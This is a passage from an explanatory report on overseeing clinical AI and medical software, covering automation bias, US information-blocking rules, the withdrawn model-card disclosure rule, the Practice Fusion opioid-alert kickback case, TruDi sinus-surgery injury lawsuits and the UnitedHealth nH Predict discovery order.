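These duties do not yet apply. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as the triage of emergency patients, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval under other EU laws, such as medical devices.

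The two articles require most of the right things, but a hospital could probably comply with them and still miss many errors. Qazi's physicians had been taught to evaluate AI critically, but the planted errors still lowered their scores. Jabbour's clinicians had an explanation on the screen that revealed the bias. Neither article sets a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch or requires hospitals to measure the share they do catch. The staff at the Estonian laboratory already accepted the principle of oversight, so requiring them only to appoint an overseer would have changed little.

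van Voorst concludes that where clinicians cannot understand a system, the law should stop treating them as its overseers and give the job to somebody else. A hospital could, for example, have specialists test the program on stored cases with known answers. They could hardly catch an error about the patient now in bed, but they could find out which patients the program tends to get wrong and warn the clinicians.

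### What effective oversight would take

Dratsch told RSNA, the Radiological Society of North America, that users may show less automation bias if they feel accountable for their decisions. This is plausible for errors that a clinician has the means to find, but feeling accountable would not have helped the radiologists who had only a single hand X-ray.

Time is probably the hardest thing for a hospital to provide, since checking scans, like checking a scribe's notes, can use up the time the software saves. If a department's software comments on 300 scans a day, spending two more minutes on each would take ten hours of radiologists' time a day. A hospital that can't spare those hours could concentrate on the patients the software handles worst, if it knows who they are. It should also check some scans that the software marked as normal, since the scans it flags get attention anyway.

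Besides knowing the system's weaknesses, reviewers need something to check it against, such as the original images and earlier scans. Hanhart and Zohar also want trainees to record their own reading before they see the machine's. They cite a randomised comparison, using written cases and a language model, in which overall accuracy was about the same whichever reading came first. Recording the clinician's reading first would still help a later review, because it would show whether she missed the problem or noticed it and then deferred to the machine.

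Qazi's trial showed that general lessons about AI are not enough. Clinicians also need to practice doing the task alone, because they may lose the skill. Hanhart and Zohar describe a study in which endoscopists who had been using AI found precancerous growths in 22.4% of their unassisted colonoscopies, compared with 28.4% before the AI was introduced. The patients or the workload may have changed between the two periods, and another trial found no such decline after its AI was withdrawn. A trainee who has always worked with the software may never acquire the skill.

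The authority to question a result matters most for staff with less standing than doctors. A radiographer or nurse who doubts a result must be able to stop and ask for a second opinion without having to prove the machine wrong. Someone also has to collect these objections. Hanhart and Zohar point out that the diagnostic systems they discuss do not learn from clinicians who overrule them, so correcting an error for one patient does not prevent it for the next.

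A hospital could measure how often its own staff catch a machine's errors by mixing known errors into their work, as the experimenters did, and correcting them before they affect anyone's care. Suppose it found that its radiologists caught 60% of a certain kind of error. It would have to decide whether it could accept missing the other 40%, and it could no longer tell a court that review by a radiologist was a complete safeguard. A radiologist accused of missing such an error could point out that her colleagues also missed 40% of them.

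## Companies that withhold or shape information, and the United States rules against it

A hospital can measure how many of a machine's errors its staff catch, but it may need the manufacturer to explain where the errors come from. It may also need a patient's records from another hospital, which uses a rival company's software. Companies and hospitals sometimes have a good reason to refuse these requests, such as protecting the patient's privacy, but refusing can also be profitable. A software company keeps more customers if their records are expensive to move, and a hospital keeps more patients if they can't easily take their records elsewhere.

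In 2016 Congress banned unjustified refusals of this kind, known as information blocking, in the 21st Century Cures Act. According to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026), federal policymakers had concluded that restrictive contracts, excessive fees and strategic delays were making it harder for patients to get their records and reducing the return on public spending on health software.

### What the law prohibits

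A person or organisation commits information blocking by doing something likely to interfere with others getting, sharing or using electronic health information, or to seriously discourage them from trying, unless a law requires the action or an exception covers it. This definition comes from an enforcement alert by HHS-OIG (2025), the inspector general's office at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS).

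The ban covers health care providers, developers of certified software, and the exchanges and networks that carry records between organisations. Another part of HHS, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), writes the criteria that certified software must meet. Nearly all hospitals use certified software because their Medicare payments depend on it. The ban does not cover a company as a developer if it sells only uncertified products, as some makers of AI scribes may.

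The law treats providers more leniently than the others:

| | Developers, exchanges and networks | Health care providers |
|---|---|---|
| What they must have known | They knew, or should have known, that the practice was likely to interfere | They knew that the practice was unreasonable and likely to interfere |
| Main consequence | A fine of up to $1 million per violation | Lower Medicare payments |
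| In force since | September 2023 | July 2024 |

McDermott Will & Schulte's *ASTP's HTI-5 Relaxes Certification Criteria While Tightening Information Blocking Exceptions* sets out different knowledge standards for developers and providers. The developers' standard resembles the philosophers' test of what a person could reasonably have foreseen. A developer can break the law through ignorance that was its own fault, whereas a provider must actually have known that it was behaving unreasonably. The provider standard makes some sense for a small medical office that did not design its software and may not know why a file won't send, but it also gives a hospital a reason not to ask its lawyers whether its practices are reasonable.

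ONC can also withdraw a developer's certification, which may worry a large company more than a fine, since its customers need certified software. A hospital that blocks information loses three-quarters of that year's increase in its Medicare rates. If Medicare pays it $100 million a year for inpatients and the rates were due to rise by 3%, the loss is $2.25 million. Individual clinicians face lower Medicare pay and a public notice giving their name, address and what they did (Reynolds, 2026, *10 ways your practice could be information blocking without knowing it*). HHS has so far set penalties only for providers in certain Medicare programmes, so a nursing home outside them could break the law without being penalised.

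### A refused request

Suppose a woman has a biopsy and wants the laboratory report so that a specialist at another hospital can read it. The first hospital refuses. It holds every result until the doctor who ordered the test has signed it off, and that doctor is away for two weeks. Reynolds mentions holds like this among the old habits that now get medical practices into trouble. The legal test would go roughly as follows:

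1. Does the ban cover the hospital? Yes, because it is a health care provider.
2. Is the report electronic health information? Yes, it is part of her EHR.
3. Is the hold likely to interfere with her access? Almost certainly. Feldesman's *ONC Releases Details on Info Blocking Complaints* explains that providers must answer patients' requests without unreasonable delay, and two weeks is a long time for someone who may have cancer.
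4. Does another law require the hold? Some states require a short delay for certain sensitive results. Suppose hers does not.
5. Does an exception apply? A provider may withhold information to prevent harm, but if a patient asks for her own results, the harm has to be a danger to somebody's life or physical safety. Wanting to spare her a shock is not enough.
6. Did the hospital know that the hold was unreasonable?

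The first five answers go against the hospital, so the case depends on the sixth, which is whether the hospital knew the hold broke the rules. If a compliance officer had warned managers in the spring, it knew. If the hold dated from the days of paper records and nobody had thought about it since, the hospital may not have known, in which case HHS could not penalise it, even though the woman had waited just as long. A software company that had built the hold into its product, with no way to switch it off, would find it much harder to claim that it did not know.

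She could also complain to HHS's Office for Civil Rights, which enforces the older privacy law, HIPAA. But HIPAA normally gives a provider 30 days to supply records, so this hospital would not yet be late.

### The case for refusing

Some exceptions protect people other than the organisation that refuses to share. A hospital may withhold records to protect a patient's privacy or keep its systems secure. It has a strong argument for caution, because nobody can take back a record once it reaches the wrong person. The risk grows with the amount of sharing. Mondaq's *TEFCA Expansion Signals Heightened Federal Scrutiny Of Health Information Sharing* reports that a national exchange network had carried more than a billion records by June 2026, up from 10 million less than a year earlier. More than 75 health systems had signed a letter demanding independent vetting of the network's participants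 and monitoring for fraud.

A hospital that refuses a suspicious request from an unknown company may therefore be doing its job. But "security" is also a convenient excuse for refusing a competitor, so the exceptions set conditions. To rely on the security exception, a hospital has to show that its precaution addresses a real risk and is no broader than necessary, and that it treats similar requests alike.

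Other exceptions concern cost and effort. An organisation may refuse a request it cannot feasibly meet, offer the information in a different form, or charge a fee that covers its costs and a reasonable profit. It cannot charge patients for electronic access to their own records. These exceptions are reasonable in principle, since somebody has to pay for the connections between systems, but outsiders find it hard to judge what a connection costs.

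In a 2025 survey described in TechTarget's *Health information orgs blame developers for blocking data-sharing*, 59% of regional organisations that run record exchanges said developers charged unreasonable fees in ways that might block information, down from 81% in 2019. In addition, 30% complained about contract language, and 42% said hospitals used ownership and other affiliations to keep information from outsiders. The exchanges pay these fees, so they have an interest in calling them unreasonable, and the survey measured opinions rather than proven violations. But the same kinds of organisation answered in 2019, so the fall in complaints about fees is probably real. The share reporting at least one possible instance of blocking, by anyone, also fell, from 91% to 71%.

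In December 2025, HHS proposed to narrow the exceptions. Under the proposal, an organisation could no longer have defended an arrangement by saying the other side had agreed to it if the price was above the market rate or the contract was take-it-or-leave-it. The final rule, published in October 2026, left the exceptions unchanged. ONC has said it may still adopt the changes, separately or in another rule, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026).

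### Complaints and enforcement

The ban took effect on 5 April 2021, but nobody could be fined for breaking it until 1 September 2023, when HHS-OIG's power to fine developers began. That power did not apply to earlier conduct. Pitman (2026) writes in *The Wait Is Over* that there had been no enforcement since 2021.

On 3 September 2025 HHS announced that it would begin actively enforcing the ban, and the alert from HHS-OIG and ONC followed the next day. HHS promised more resources and asked the public to report violations. In February 2026 Thomas Keane, the head of ONC, said that his office was sending software developers notices about possible breaches of their certification. These notices can lead to a loss of certification, but only HHS-OIG can impose fines. HHS-OIG had investigations under way but would not say when it might act, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *Key Takeaways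 From The 2026 ASTP Annual Meeting* (2026).

Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports that the law firm Holland & Knight knew by November of a number of active HHS-OIG investigations. Neither that article nor the other legal updates from the autumn mention a fine. HHS-OIG gathers evidence and gives the organisation a chance to discuss it before sending a demand for payment, which the organisation can appeal. A case opened in late 2025 could therefore easily take until 2027.

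Complaints have risen much faster than enforcement. ASTP (2025), as ONC was then called, had counted 1,336 possible claims of information blocking by the end of August 2025. Pitman reports nearly 1,600 complaints by February 2026, and Reynolds reports 2,450 possible claims by October 2026. That works out to about 25 a month before the announcement and 83 a month after it. HHS had just told the public where to complain and that someone would read the complaints, so the increase doesn't show that blocking became more common.

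Of the 1,336 claims up to August 2025, 1,062 concerned health care providers and 215 concerned developers of certified software. In the survey of exchanges, more respondents accused developers (62%) than hospitals (49%). Patients and exchanges see different parts of the system. Patients, who made most of the claims, deal with the hospital's records office. If the hospital can't send a patient's file because its software supplier charges too much for a connection, the patient sees only the refusal. The hospital may then take the blame for a choice it did not make, much as a clinician does in a moral crumple zone.

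HHS-OIG cannot investigate every complaint and gives priority to practices that harm patients, seriously impair care, last a long time, cost public or private payers money, or involve actual knowledge. The priority on actual knowledge may partly undo the stricter standard for developers, because a developer that should have known about a problem but didn't gets lower priority than one that knew.

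The woman with the biopsy gains something from this process even if it never leads to a penalty. On her own, she was a weak forum by Bovens's standard, because the records office could refuse her without consequence. HHS-OIG can demand documents and interview staff, but it acts long after she needed the report, and probably would not act at all over a single two-week delay.

### Errors the ban does not reach

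The ban covers people who obstruct access to a patient's information. It was not written for orders that get lost inside a hospital's own system, as they did in the unknown queue in Spokane. Nobody there had been obstructed when asking for information, and the doctors did not know that anything was missing. A lawyer could try to argue that a faulty menu interferes with the "use" of health information, but the fault was a matter of safe design, which HHS regulates through other rules.

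The ban also doesn't make shared information more accurate. If Kathryn's record attributed her pets' medicines to her, faster sharing would only have spread the mistake to more doctors. The ban covers information about patients rather than about machines. Kathryn might have used it to get her prescription records, but it probably would not have made Bamboo Health reveal how it calculated her score.

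### Contracts that kept software faults secret

Hospitals once had trouble telling each other about faults in their software. *Health Care Information Technology Vendors' "Hold Harmless" Clause* (Koppel and Kreda, 2009) described contracts that protected software companies in two ways. Some clauses made the hospital and its clinicians liable for harm to patients, even if the company's software was faulty and the company had known about it. Confidentiality clauses could also stop a hospital from telling others about the fault.

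The companies justified the first kind of clause by treating doctors as "learned intermediaries", experts who stand between the software and the patient and can recognise its mistakes. The experiments with planted errors show that this justification is weak. Doctors are even less likely to catch an error if a contract has prevented another hospital from warning theirs about it, and it is then less fair to blame them for missing it.

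Companies had some legitimate reasons to restrict certain details. A detailed report of a security hole could help an attacker, and screenshots might reveal designs to a competitor. These reasons don't justify keeping customers from learning that a program miscalculates doses.

The Cures Act addressed the problem separately from information blocking. A 2020 rule bars developers of certified software from restricting communication about matters such as its usability, security and users' experience of it, except for limited restrictions to protect things like trade secrets. A hospital can therefore warn others about a dangerous screen, but it does not have to, and it may prefer not to publicize its own accident. Wachter could publish the account of UCSF's Septra overdose only because managers chose to let him.

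Being allowed to talk also does little to help a hospital that does not know what to ask. Cerner's customers had discussed the unknown queue on the company's own forum for years before Spokane lost its first order. Lawsuits can force a company to disclose more, but usually only after somebody has been hurt.

### The disclosure rule for predictive models

In December 2023, ONC adopted a rule requiring developers of certified software to publish information about the predictive models they supplied, in disclosures often called model cards. Healthcare Dive reported that users would see how a tool should be used, its known risks and how the developer maintained it. The requirement took effect a year later. The California Attorney General (2026) described further items on a model card, including the patients the tool was meant for, the nature of its training data and inputs, and how it was externally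 validated.

Such a card could have helped a hospital considering the first Epic Sepsis Model. Its list of inputs would have included antibiotic orders, which might have led someone to ask whether the model was predicting sepsis or repeating what doctors already suspected. Its validation section would have shown whether anyone outside the company had tested the model. The card would not have shown how accurate the model was on the hospital's own wards.

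The December 2025 proposal included removing the requirement, and ONC adopted that change in the final rule, which takes effect on 28 December 2026. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) explains that developers will no longer have to supply these facts or follow the rule's requirements for managing the risks of their predictive models. The old duties remain in the regulations until that date.

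ONC gave two main reasons for the change. Developers had reported that most clinicians did not engage with the information. According to Healthcare Dive, the government also said when it proposed the change that it had no public evidence that disclosure had improved patient care, for example by getting "deficient or untested algorithms" removed. The government expects the final rule as a whole to save more than $1.5 billion.

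The first reason is believable, since a doctor with a full waiting room is unlikely to read about a model's training data. But the committee that decides whether to buy the model and what threshold to set has more time to read about it and more need to. The second reason is weaker than it sounds. The requirement had been in force for only about a year when the government proposed removing it. Hospitals also seldom publish why they turned a product down, and if a committee rejected a bad sepsis model because of its model card, there would be no accident to study.

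Hospitals and clinicians objected that they would now have to vet the models themselves. They can still ask for the same facts as a condition of buying, and developers may have other duties, such as meeting the FDA's requirements for some AI products. A large hospital group can probably insist on getting these facts, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power and may have nobody who knows what to ask for. The hospitals least able to test a model will therefore also find it hardest to learn about it. Hospitals are also unlikely to get lower prices in return. According to Legal 500, ONC assumes that developers will mostly spend what they save on innovation.

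The final rule also relaxes some testing requirements. Developers will no longer have to submit plans for testing their products in real use, and they can declare that they followed a safety-focused design process without reporting the results of tests with users. The Ontario audit of AI scribes showed the danger of relying on such declarations.

ONC may return to AI oversight in its next set of rules, which it could propose before the end of 2026. Without the disclosure rule, a hospital still has to look into its models, but after an accident it can more easily claim that it could not have known, and others will find that claim harder to disprove.

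### Practice Fusion and the paid alert

Companies can also influence doctors by choosing what information to show them. Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, sold record software to medical offices, not hospitals. Like hospital systems, the software displayed clinical decision support alerts, which doctors had reason to think were based on medical evidence.

In January 2020 Practice Fusion, an electronic health records vendor, agreed to pay $145 million to settle criminal and civil investigations. *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million to Resolve Criminal and Civil Investigations* (United States Department of Justice, 2020) describes the scheme. Practice Fusion admitted that it had asked for and received kickbacks from an opioid manufacturer. The manufacturer paid nearly $1 million for a pain alert meant to increase prescriptions of extended-release opioids, which release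 the drug over many hours. Practice Fusion had promoted the alert as a good investment because doctors would prescribe more of the drugs. It had also let drug companies help design alerts, including by choosing the medical guidelines behind them and the patients who would trigger them. Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, pleaded guilty later that year to charges that included paying Practice Fusion.

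Bloomberg's *In Secret Deal With Drugmaker, Health-Records Tool Pushed Opioids to Doctors* (2020) describes a pop-up alert that showed doctors a question about the patient's pain, then a menu of treatments that included opioids. The alert appeared about 230 million times between 2016 and the spring of 2019. In 2016 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had advised doctors starting opioids for chronic pain to use immediate-release drugs first, so the alert was promoting the less cautious choice.

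Prosecutors said that doctors who received the alert prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than doctors who did not. The alert may not have caused the whole difference, because it was aimed at patients in pain, who are more likely to need opioids anyway. The company committed a crime by taking the money, regardless of how much the alert changed prescribing.

A doctor who followed the Practice Fusion alert chose the prescription and should have known the risks of opioids, but she had no way to know that a manufacturer had helped write the advice. Ignoring the alert would have protected her patients, whereas doctors at UCSF ignored a correct alert because they had learned to dismiss alerts after seeing too many written in good faith.

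The information-blocking ban would not have helped, because nobody had withheld a record. Prosecutors relied mainly on the law against kickbacks in federal health programmes. Federal certification rules required that doctors be able to look up who had funded an alert's development. That requirement was in force while the pain alert ran, but it did not expose the scheme. ONC is removing it, along with other requirements.

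Investigators with the power to demand documents did expose it. As part of the settlement, Practice Fusion had to publish documents about its conduct on a website, where doctors who had seen the alert could finally read how it got onto their screens.

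## Injuries in computer-guided sinus surgery and the division of legal liability

Prosecutors could force Practice Fusion to hand over its documents, but a patient who thinks a machine contributed to her injury has to persuade a court to order a company to do so, and she may need some of those documents to make her case. Two women in Texas have faced this difficulty in suing Acclarent, which sold the TruDi Navigation System, a device that shows where an instrument is inside a patient's head. Both women had strokes after sinus operations in which the surgeon used the system.

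### How TruDi guides a surgeon

The sinuses are hollow spaces in the skull, some of them close to the brain and to the carotid arteries that supply it with blood. A surgeon who works through the nostril can see the surface in front of the instrument but not what lies behind the bone. A navigation system helps in roughly this way:

1. The patient has a scan before the operation, which gives the system a three-dimensional map of her head.
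2. At the start of the operation, the team matches the map to her actual head, for example by touching points on her face with a tracked probe.
3. The system tracks the instrument as the surgeon moves it.
4. A screen marks the instrument's position on the scan.

If the match is wrong by three millimetres, the screen shows the instrument three millimetres from its real position, and the picture looks just as sharp. Like the "no dose" message on the Therac-25, this position is distorted information that the operator has little reason to doubt.

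In 2021 Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added machine learning to TruDi. The software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy on the scan. A feature called TruPath then draws the "shortest, valid path" between two points the surgeon chooses. The newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat compares TruDi to a map app that locates the driver and suggests a route but does not drive the car.

Locating an instrument and suggesting a route are different functions. TruDi could already show an instrument's position before 2021. A wrong label on an artery or a bad route would suggest a fault in the machine learning, but a wrong position might come from the tracking or from a mistake in setting up the system.

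### What the injury reports can establish

Reuters investigated TruDi in February 2026, in an article republished as Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026). It compared the reports that the FDA had received before and after the change:

- In about three years before the AI: seven malfunctions and one injury
- From late 2021 to November 2025: at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events, with at least 10 people injured

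In one case, fluid from around the brain reportedly leaked from a patient's nose. In another, a surgeon punctured the base of a patient's skull. Most of the injuries allegedly involved wrong information about where the instruments were. Tracking the instruments is TruDi's older function, and the 2021 software may have interfered with it, but the reports do not establish that.

Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent and TruDi in 2024, said the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong. It said there was "no credible evidence" that TruDi or its AI had caused any of the alleged injuries.

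Integra is right about the reports, although it has an obvious interest in this answer. Reports rose from fewer than three a year to about 25, roughly nine times as many. If surgeons also used TruDi nine times as often, the risk in each operation stayed the same, but Reuters does not give the number of operations. The FDA cautions that its reports often lack detail, that several may describe one incident, and that they cannot establish blame on their own. Staff may also report more problems once they have heard of others, or may never report an injury that they attribute to bad luck.

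The number of reports about a device can differ greatly from the number of real faults. There were at least 16 reports that another device, a heart monitor made by Medtronic, had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed them all and concluded that its device had missed only one abnormal rhythm. But this was the maker's own review, and the company would not fully explain what had gone wrong in each case.

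The TruDi figures are a good reason to investigate. Investigators would need the number of operations and injuries with each version of the software to tell whether the AI made operations more dangerous. They would also need the record of what the screen displayed to find out what happened in a particular patient's operation.

### The two strokes

Erin Ralph had sinus surgery in Fort Worth in June 2022. The surgeon, Marc Dean, inflated a small balloon to widen the opening of a sinus. Ralph alleges in her lawsuit that TruDi "misled and misdirected" him and that the operation injured a carotid artery, which led to a blood clot and a stroke. Surgeons later removed a section of her skull to give her brain room to swell. More than a year afterwards, she still found it hard to walk without a brace.

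Donna Fernihough had a similar operation with the same surgeon in May 2023 and had a stroke that day. According to her suit, her carotid artery "blew" and blood sprayed onto an Acclarent representative who was watching.

Fernihough's suit also alleges that Acclarent's president wanted the AI in the product "as a marketing tool" and that the company set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Reuters could not review the supporting material, which is under a protective order. Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits.

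The meaning of the 80% figure depends on what the company was measuring. If it meant that the software would label eight out of ten structures correctly, a surgeon could expect frequent mistakes. Engineers also measure such software by how much the area it marks overlaps with the area an expert marks. An 80% overlap could mean slightly wrong edges everywhere, or nearly perfect edges with one important piece missing. Either way, the figure concerns the new features and is little evidence of how accurately TruDi located an instrument.

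### One injury and several possible defendants

No court has decided what caused Ralph's stroke. If the instrument injured the artery while the screen showed the instrument in a safe position, a Texas court would have to consider separately the liability of the surgeon, the hospital and the companies behind the device.

To win a negligence claim against a surgeon, a patient has to prove that the surgeon fell below the standard of a reasonably careful surgeon in the same circumstances, and that this caused the injury. The surgeon could answer that he relied on an authorised device. The patient's expert might reply that a careful surgeon compares the screen with what he can see and stops if they don't match. Ralph's lawyer told a judge that Dean's records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery". This supports Ralph's claim against the maker if the screen was the reason,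 but it would support a claim against Dean if other signs should have warned him.

The surgeon's knowledge of the device also matters. Dean had consulted for Acclarent since 2014 and received more than $550,000 from it through 2024, at least $135,000 of it for work related to TruDi. Fernihough's suit claims that Dean warned the company of unresolved issues when it was planning to add AI. Reuters could not establish whether he did, and his lawyer said he could not comment. Such a warning would be strong evidence of what the company knew. But it would also raise the question of how far Dean should have trusted the screen, and Acclarent could argue that he needed no further warning from the company.

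A hospital would normally pay for its employees' negligence, but many American surgeons are not hospital employees, so the patient may have to show that the hospital or its staff did something wrong. For example, a technician may have aligned the scan poorly with the patient's head, or managers may have kept a system in use after earlier malfunctions. American hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, so a hospital should be able to find out whether the problem had occurred there before.

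Under product liability, the patient only has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her injury, so a company can owe compensation even if it did nothing blameworthy. Copies of a program are normally identical, so the dispute is likely to be about the program's design or what the company told surgeons about the program's limits.

In Texas, a patient who claims that a design was defective must also show that a safer design was available. The pre-2021 version of TruDi is an obvious candidate, and one suit alleges that the product was "arguably safer" then. This argument works only if the new software contributed to the injury, because the old version would have been no safer if the fault lay in tracking that both versions shared.

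It is also unclear which company is legally responsible for the design. Acclarent says it only distributed TruDi and did not design or manufacture it. Texas law generally protects a seller from liability for a product it did not make, unless the seller took part in the design, knew of the defect or another exception in the statute applies. The claims about Acclarent's president and the 80% goal could therefore matter even if the new features did not cause the stroke, because they suggest that Acclarent helped decide what the product would be.

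If more than one party is liable, the jury gives each a percentage of the responsibility. Suppose Ralph's medical bills and lost earnings came to $2 million, and a jury assigned 30% to the surgeon and 70% to the manufacturer. The surgeon's share would be $600,000 and the manufacturer's $1.4 million. Because the manufacturer's share is over half, Ralph could collect the full $2 million from it.

If the patient could not prove a defect, the jury might blame the surgeon for more of the injury or find nobody liable. She also has a financial reason to look for a defect, because Texas limits what a patient can recover from doctors for pain and similar losses to $250,000, and the limit does not apply to manufacturers.

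### Clearance by comparison with an older device

The FDA requires clinical trials for new drugs, but makers of most AI-enabled devices do not have to test them on patients. They can instead show that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Makers of navigation systems normally do this. Alexander Everhart, an expert on device regulation at Washington University in St. Louis, told Reuters that makers cite older devices that had no AI. He does not think this approach can ensure that AI-enabled devices are safe and effective.

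The FDA may learn a good deal about how a device locates an instrument by comparing it with an older navigation system. The comparison is less useful for judging whether new software labels an artery correctly, since the older device did not label arteries. Without a clinical trial, surgeons and hospitals may have no independent error rate to consult. The best evidence may then be the company's own test results, which a patient can see only if the company releases them or a court orders it to.

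This route also gives the maker less protection in court than the FDA's much stricter approval process does. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the United States Supreme Court allowed a patient to sue over the design of a pacemaker that the FDA had cleared as equivalent to an older device, without judging the design itself to be safe. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the court barred most state-law claims about devices that had been through the stricter process.

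That arrangement relies heavily on lawsuits to reveal faults, which they do only after an injury. Researchers at Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls, 43% of them within a year of authorisation. According to Reuters, that was about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules. About 15 of the 40 scientists in the FDA's main unit for assessing medical AI were laid off or left in 2025. A government spokesman said the FDA applied the same rigorous standards as before.

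### How jurors judge a doctor who used AI

In the United States, juries often decide whether a doctor was negligent. Two experiments tested whether a machine's advice changes their view.

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave each of 2,000 American adults one of four versions of a story about a cancer patient. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a drug or an unusual one, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. When the system recommended the standard dose, participants judged the doctor less harshly if he had accepted the advice. When it recommended an unusual dose, rejecting the advice and giving the standard dose did not similarly soften their judgment.

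In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues asked 1,334 adults about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer. The figures are the shares who sided with the patient:

| What the AI had found | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
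| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |

A radiologist who missed something the AI had found faced much greater legal risk than one who had worked alone. Agreeing with the AI brought little benefit, since the small differences between the first two rows could be due to chance. A radiologist who wanted only to avoid being sued would therefore have a reason to accept every flag the software raised, even if most were wrong.

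When Bernstein and colleagues told participants that half of the AI's positive findings were false, the share siding with the patient over the missed brain bleed fell from about 73% to 49%. The drop for cancer was much smaller. The Michigan figures for sepsis alerts would help a doctor even more, but she could use such figures only if someone had tested the software and she had access to the results.

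Neither experiment matches the TruDi cases exactly. A wrong position on a screen is a false measurement, and a surgeon who relies on it may not see this as accepting advice. Participants also judged short written stories alone, whereas real jurors hear experts from both sides and discuss the case. The experiments are better evidence of how a machine's advice shifts blame than of how often patients would win.

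### Ralph's attempts to get documents

Ralph tried to question Acclarent before she sued, which Texas allows in some circumstances so that a person can investigate a possible claim. The *AI Litigation Update* from the American law firm Manatt explains that she had already obtained information from the surgeon and from the maker of another device used in the operation. She wanted to know who had supplied the AI and why Acclarent had decided to include it. Acclarent's lawyers offered a sworn statement that would name the supplier and say whether the FDA had approved the AI, but she turned it down and asked for more.

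A trial judge ordered Acclarent to answer questions and produce documents in April 2024, but on 7 June an appeals court told him to cancel the order. According to eDiscovery Today's *Mandamus Relief Granted for Presuit Deposition and Production Order* (2024), the appeals court found that Ralph had mostly repeated the wording of the rule without giving facts to show why she needed the information. Her lawyer had also admitted that some evidence of defects was already available. Justice Walker (2024), in *In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas*, ordered her to pay the costs of the proceeding.

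Such limits serve a sensible purpose, because without them anyone with a suspicion could put a company to great expense before making an accusation a court could test. But the deadline for her claim was 21 June, two weeks after the ruling. Her lawyers had argued that she did not want to bring an expensive product case unless she had to. Now she had to sue without knowing much about the software or lose the chance to sue.

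In a lawsuit, each side can normally demand relevant evidence from the other, a process called discovery, but companies may black out passages they consider secret or irrelevant. Asharq Al-Awsat reported that on 21 September 2026 the Fifth Court of Appeals in Texas refused a petition from Acclarent about redacted parts of documents. The petition probably came from Ralph's case, because she sued in Dallas County, which that court covers. The refusal presumably left in place a lower court's order to reveal the passages. The court did not find that TruDi was defective or had injured anyone.

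By then more than four years had passed since Ralph's operation. The documents may contain test results, complaints from surgeons or discussions of the 80% goal. They may also show that Acclarent tested the software carefully, which would weaken her claim and return more attention to how the surgical team used it.

### The UnitedHealth order

A second case shows how the kind of claim determines which documents a court will order a party to produce. UnitedHealth, an American insurer, and its subsidiary naviHealth used a program called nH Predict in connection with nursing facility care for patients who had left hospital. The estate of Gene Lokken and other plaintiffs claim that the companies used it to stop paying for care that patients still needed. UnitedHealth calls the idea that nH Predict makes coverage decisions a "faulty premise".

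Federal law blocked several of the plaintiffs' claims, but the plaintiffs could still argue that UnitedHealth had broken its contracts. UnitedHealth had told members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide their insurance claims. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (9 March 2026) therefore focused on whether people or the program had made the decisions.

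| UnitedHealth had to provide | UnitedHealth could withhold |
|---|---|
| Documents on how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions | Its source code, data, rules and underlying medical guidelines |
| The names of the people who developed and approved it | Disciplinary records of all naviHealth employees |
| Records of the company's AI Review Board and the names of its members | Documents analysing whether care met accepted medical standards |
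| Savings it expected on care after hospital | The company's overall value, revenue and profits |

The judge thought the source code was irrelevant to a breach-of-contract claim. This seems right, because the plaintiffs can prove that a program replaced a doctor without knowing how the program made its calculations. Ralph has to prove that a product was defective, so technical records may be much more important to her.

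The judge also ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents from January 2017 onwards, although the company said it had not used nH Predict until July 2019. She cited a Senate investigation, which found that the company's rate of refusing claims for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. Like the rise in TruDi reports, this increase does not prove that the software was the cause. Records of what employees did before 2019, how their bosses assessed them and what instructions they received afterwards could help explain the increase.

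Besides the individuals who signed the refusals, the order covered the performance reviews and pay of coordinators who recommend care, which might show whether the company rewarded coordinators for following the program. A doctor who approved a refusal may have had formal authority to disagree but a strong reason not to use it.

Hilton, in *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*, reports that UnitedHealth had to produce tens of thousands of documents and got a 30-day extension. In May, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) reset the deadlines for evidence and for deciding whether the plaintiffs could sue on behalf of a larger group. In August, the two sides were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence more than a year after the deadline, according to *Plaintiffs' Memorandum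 of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026). The March order in the case, which began in 2023, left open whether nH Predict had decided anyone's coverage.

### What doctors, hospitals and companies want

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest group of physicians in the United States, published a brief in October 2026 on who should be liable when AI harms a patient. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the brief divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems. The brief also targets indemnification clauses, in which one party to a contract agrees to cover the other's legal costs. According to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026), the AMA argues that physicians do not control much of how companies build AI and hospitals introduce it, so they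 should not be expected to prevent the software from harming patients.
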